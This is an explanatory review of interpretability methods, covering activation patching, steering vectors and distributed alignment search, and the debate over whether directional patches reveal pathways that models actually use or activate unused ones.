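These tests are much stronger evidence that the model uses the edited state than a probe's accuracy is. In the original model and in a version fine-tuned only on final answers, a probe could read the hidden bit perfectly at the edited token, because the bit is written there, but the edit produced the right next bit no more often than chance. The model computed from the edited value only after training on the intermediate states. A second model, Mistral-7B, reached 93 and 94 percent after the same training.

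The result was less clear in Q8 when the model wrote its own sequence of states instead of receiving the correct one. The next bit followed the edit on 66 percent of items in Q8, below the 70 percent threshold the team had set in advance, and on 90 percent in D8. The final answer followed the edited state on 72 percent of items in Q8 and 85 percent in D8.

The subspace needed only one dimension in Q8 and two in D8, but the number of dimensions did not indicate how many pathways read the subspace. In Q8, blocking one attention connection in layer 22 removed 94 percent of the edit's effect. In D8, blocking four connections together removed 69 percent.

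### Steering without restoring the natural activation

Shih and colleagues also steered the Q8 model with a function vector built from the average outputs of a few attention heads. It produced the target bit on 64 percent of test items, so its outputs looked fairly similar to those of the first edit. But the vector was 2.19 times as long as the corresponding 16-dimensional edit, and only 6 to 13 percent of its squared length was in that edit's subspace, so the two edits changed the activations differently.

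They then tested whether steering on ordinary language tasks recreates the activation the model would produce itself. The tasks were changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt gave ten examples and a new word. The examples had the right answers in the correct version, while the shuffled version attached the same answers to the wrong words.

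Each edit started from the shuffled prompt and changed only the final token's activation. The outcome was the log-probability of the right answer minus that of an alternative, averaged over 64 new prompts per model. As a reference, the team replaced the final token's activation with its value from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. The table gives each edit's effect as a fraction of the effect of this replacement.

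| Edit | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activation, chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Correct-prompt activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, full length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector, natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural difference for the same prompt, enlarged | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural difference, enlarged | 0.613 | 0.085 |
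| Steering vector for another task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector | 0.175 | −0.316 |

"Natural length" is the distance between the activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. Its median was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The steering vectors were 77 times as long in Qwen (210.80) and 26 times as long in Llama (20.22). The last four rows use vectors as long as the full steering vector.

The reference edit is almost certain to work, because replacing the activation after the last layer copies in the correct prompt's prediction for the first token of the answer. The one-layer patch is more informative. Restoring the model's own activation at that site did not change the answer, so the steering vector cannot have worked simply by restoring that activation.

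The natural difference has almost no effect at this site, so it is less surprising that a steering vector of the same length has none either. The task information may still be at earlier tokens, where the patch left the shuffled prompt's activations in place. These results therefore rule out one local explanation of steering, but they don't rule out a natural task state elsewhere in the network.

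The effect of this kind of patch can depend heavily on the layer. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied how Llama-3.3-70B represents its conversation partner's expertise. For pairs of dialogues that differed in one participant's expertise, they added the difference in activation at one layer, which is the same edit as patching. They used a probe on the last layer to measure the effect as a fraction of the full difference. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8 of 80, where expertise was easiest to detect, and 0.86 at layer 36. Random vectors of equal length produced no comparable rise.

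The method itself causes part of the increase, since the effect has to reach 1 when the patch and the probe are at the same layer. But patches at later layers also changed about a third of the model's five most likely next tokens, while the patch at layer 8 left them almost unchanged. The experiment used one model and 28 synthetic dialogues, so the exact layers may differ in other settings. Even so, a null result at one layer is only weak evidence that the model never uses the property.

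Comparing the successful steering vectors with other directions of equal length helps interpret their effects. In Llama, only the vector for the task had a clear positive effect, so its direction mattered. In Qwen, three other directions worked at least as well, including a vector built for a different task. It would therefore be a mistake to call the Qwen vector "the past-tense direction" because it made the model write past tenses. Shih and colleagues caution against treating this as a general difference between Qwen and Llama, since the task, layer and strength also differed.

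The researchers also tested whether the model converts the added vector into a task state of its own. They added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, keeping whatever the layers in between had computed. If those layers had created a separate task state, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector at about layer 22 or later in Qwen, or layer 18 or later in Llama. Comparison vectors also affected the answer at those layers, so the surviving effect was not good evidence of a separate task state.

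Subtracting the vector is itself a large edit, which complicates this result. If the layers in between had cancelled 30 percent of the vector, subtracting all of it would leave a 30 percent push in the opposite direction, which could hide a task state that had formed. Measuring how much of the vector remains before subtracting it would help distinguish a hidden state from one that never formed.

The vector did not act as a general signal for "the correct answer" either. When the prompt reassigned the correct answer to a different label, the steering effect did not switch to that label, and part of it stayed with the original one.

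Shih and colleagues chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so they did not measure how often steering behaves this way. They also compared their edits with natural differences only by length. An edited activation can be close to a natural one and still lie in a direction that natural activations never take.

### Patches that activate an unused pathway

A patch along a single direction always passes the length test, because it copies only part of the difference between two natural activations and so can't move the activation farther than that difference. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show that such a patch can still change the output through a pathway that the model does not use.

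Their example is a small network that copies its input x to its output:

hidden activations = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The output does not depend on h₁. It would change if h₂ changed, but h₂ is always 0. The third activation, h₃, carries the input to the output. Suppose the current input is 1 and the researcher patches from an input of 5. The table shows four possible patches.

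| What the researcher patches | Hidden activations after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ only | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ only | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ only | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row uses the difference between the two activation vectors, (4, 0, 4). Its component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 is 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0), and the new output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. h₁ distinguishes the two inputs, and h₂ changes the output. Neither does both, but a direction that combines them appears to carry the input. Adding (2, 2, 0) would activate the same pathway.

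Transformer MLPs have many such directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions. At least three quarters of the hidden space's dimensions therefore have no effect on the MLP's output, although activations can still vary along them between prompts.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this problem in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. To find where the model represents which name comes first, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They measured how much the patch reduced the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names. A reduction of more than 100 percent means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

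| What the researchers patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Ignored part only | 0% | 13.9% |

For the MLP, the ignored part is the component that its output weights map to zero. For the residual stream, it is the component that the query weights of three name-copying attention heads map to zero, so it may still affect other heads.

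The DAS direction in the MLP depended heavily on a component that could have no effect on its own, and patching the whole MLP didn't reproduce the direction's result. This suggests that the patch activated an unused pathway. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in both checks. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, which all the information at a token passes through, and testing more than a direction's effect on the output.

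The MLP result could also arise if the layer contains two meaningful directions whose effects cancel when both change. In the small network, patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers the output by 4, exactly cancelling the increase from (1, 1, 0)/√2. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely in GPT-2, partly because they found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. There is no reason to expect random weights to contain a learned representation of name order.

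### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these patches reveal facts about how a network represents information across many activations, and that removing the ignored part is a poor test because it can reject a direction that everyone agrees is correct.

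Their example is h₃ in the small network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which accounts for all of h₃'s direct effect on it. Patching with only the second vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Under this test, most of h₃'s effect would therefore count as illusory.

This calculation leaves the second vector shorter than length one. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling it to make the problem worse, but a patch along the rescaled vector adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and gives an output of exactly 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because the output depends on only one direction in this network, and both h₃ and the misleading direction have a component along it. With rescaling, both directions pass the test. Without it, h₃ keeps 20 percent of its effect and the misleading direction keeps 40 percent.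 Either way, the test fails to identify h₃ as the better direction, which supports the objection even though the argument about rescaling is wrong.

An MLP's output weights read hundreds of directions instead of one, so the test can be more informative in GPT-2 than in the small network. Whatever one concludes about individual directions, the whole-vector patch also shows that the MLP's ordinary response to name order did not push the model towards the wrong name.

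Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The MLP direction changed the model's preferred name on only 4.2 percent of prompts, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Halving the logit difference can change a probability only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components often share a task, and that three with effects of this size could together change the answer.

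The second objection concerns factual recall. Makelov and colleagues also found directions that changed facts in GPT-2 XL, but they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so it may simply force one answer. This objection does not apply to the name experiment, where the test sentences used different names, objects and templates.

Both groups found a strong effect in the residual stream and a weak one in the MLP when they searched for name order in GPT-2. Their disagreement matters most when a researcher claims that the model normally uses a direction. The unused pathway doesn't count against the weaker claim that editing the direction can change the answer.

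### When a direction has a larger effect than the whole vector

In the residual stream, the direction that DAS found had a larger effect than the whole vector, 140.7 percent compared with 123.6 percent. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that a larger effect may only mean that the patch left out something that normally opposes the change, so it does not establish that DAS isolated the property more cleanly. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole has an effect of 4 and one part has an effect of 6, the rest must have an effect of −2.

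Training can select these directions. DAS often uses a cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, even after the patch has matched the effect of changing the whole input. On a movie-review task, DAS directions in the last layer's output had 2.0 to 4.8 times that effect in six small models. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the patch to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

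Researchers who report the effect of patching along a learned direction should also report the effect of patching the whole vector at the same site. A larger effect from the direction needs an explanation, but a smaller effect doesn't prove that the direction is correct, because patching it can activate an unused pathway and still have less effect than patching the whole vector.

### When an unnatural state is harmless

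Edits often produce states outside the natural range, even when every edited value is ordinary. Suppose a model represents the seasons as points on a circle, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). Clamping summer's first coordinate to autumn's value gives (−1, 1), which is off the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Swapping single coordinates between enough natural activations will produce some unnatural ones unless the natural region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

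They also measured the problem for mean-difference vectors, SAE reconstructions and a variant of DAS, and in each case the edited activations were further from the natural ones than in a baseline that compared natural activations with themselves. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching from another prompt tends to cause less of this disturbance than ablation does, but it does not remove the problem.

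An unnatural state is harmless if later layers don't depend on what makes it unnatural. In the small network, h₁ and h₃ are always equal in ordinary runs, but patching only h₃ gives (1, 0, 5). This mismatch doesn't matter because the output doesn't depend on h₁. Similarly, if a later layer uses only the sign of an activation, changing that activation from 3 to 30 doesn't change the layer's output.

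Whether the mismatch matters can depend on the claim being tested. Grant and colleagues point out that a change with no effect on the final output can still alter the layers in between. Such a change would be harmless in a study of the output but misleading in a study of those layers.

An edit that puts the model in an unnatural state can produce the expected result for the wrong reason. Suppose an activation normally ranges from 0 to 5 and adds its own value to an answer's logit. A second unit switches on when the activation exceeds 8 and adds three times the excess to the same logit. Clamping the activation to 10 adds 10 + 3 × 2 = 16 to the logit. The answer becomes more likely, but 6 of the 16 comes from a unit that is never active in ordinary runs.

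The edit can also cause a change that the test prompts do not reveal. If the second unit affected only answers about chemistry, answers to geography questions would look normal. Grant and colleagues demonstrate both problems in synthetic networks, but their examples do not establish how common the problems are in language models.

### Keeping edits close to natural activations

To keep edited activations closer to natural ones, Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, to the usual training objective, which rewards the desired output. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty made the edited activations more natural without reducing the edit's accuracy. A second version applies the penalty only to the dimensions that are supposed to carry the property. In synthetic tasks, this version improved the edit's performance on inputs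 unlike the training data.

They describe this as a first step. The penalty reduces all departures from natural activations, including harmless ones. It also requires a method that learns its edits, so a researcher who adds a fixed vector or clamps a dictionary feature would have to change the method to use it.

Another approach is to move along the shape that natural activations form. In the seasons example, the vector from spring to summer is (−1, 1). Adding it to summer gives (−1, 2), which is far outside the circle. Rotating summer by a quarter turn gives autumn, as does clamping both coordinates to autumn's values. Shih and colleagues mention manifold steering, the subject of a 2026 paper by Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, among the methods that describe this geometry, but they still ask for evidence that later computation uses the edited value. The one-layer patches in Qwen and Llama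 show why such evidence is needed, since the answers hardly changed even though the inserted activations came from the models themselves.
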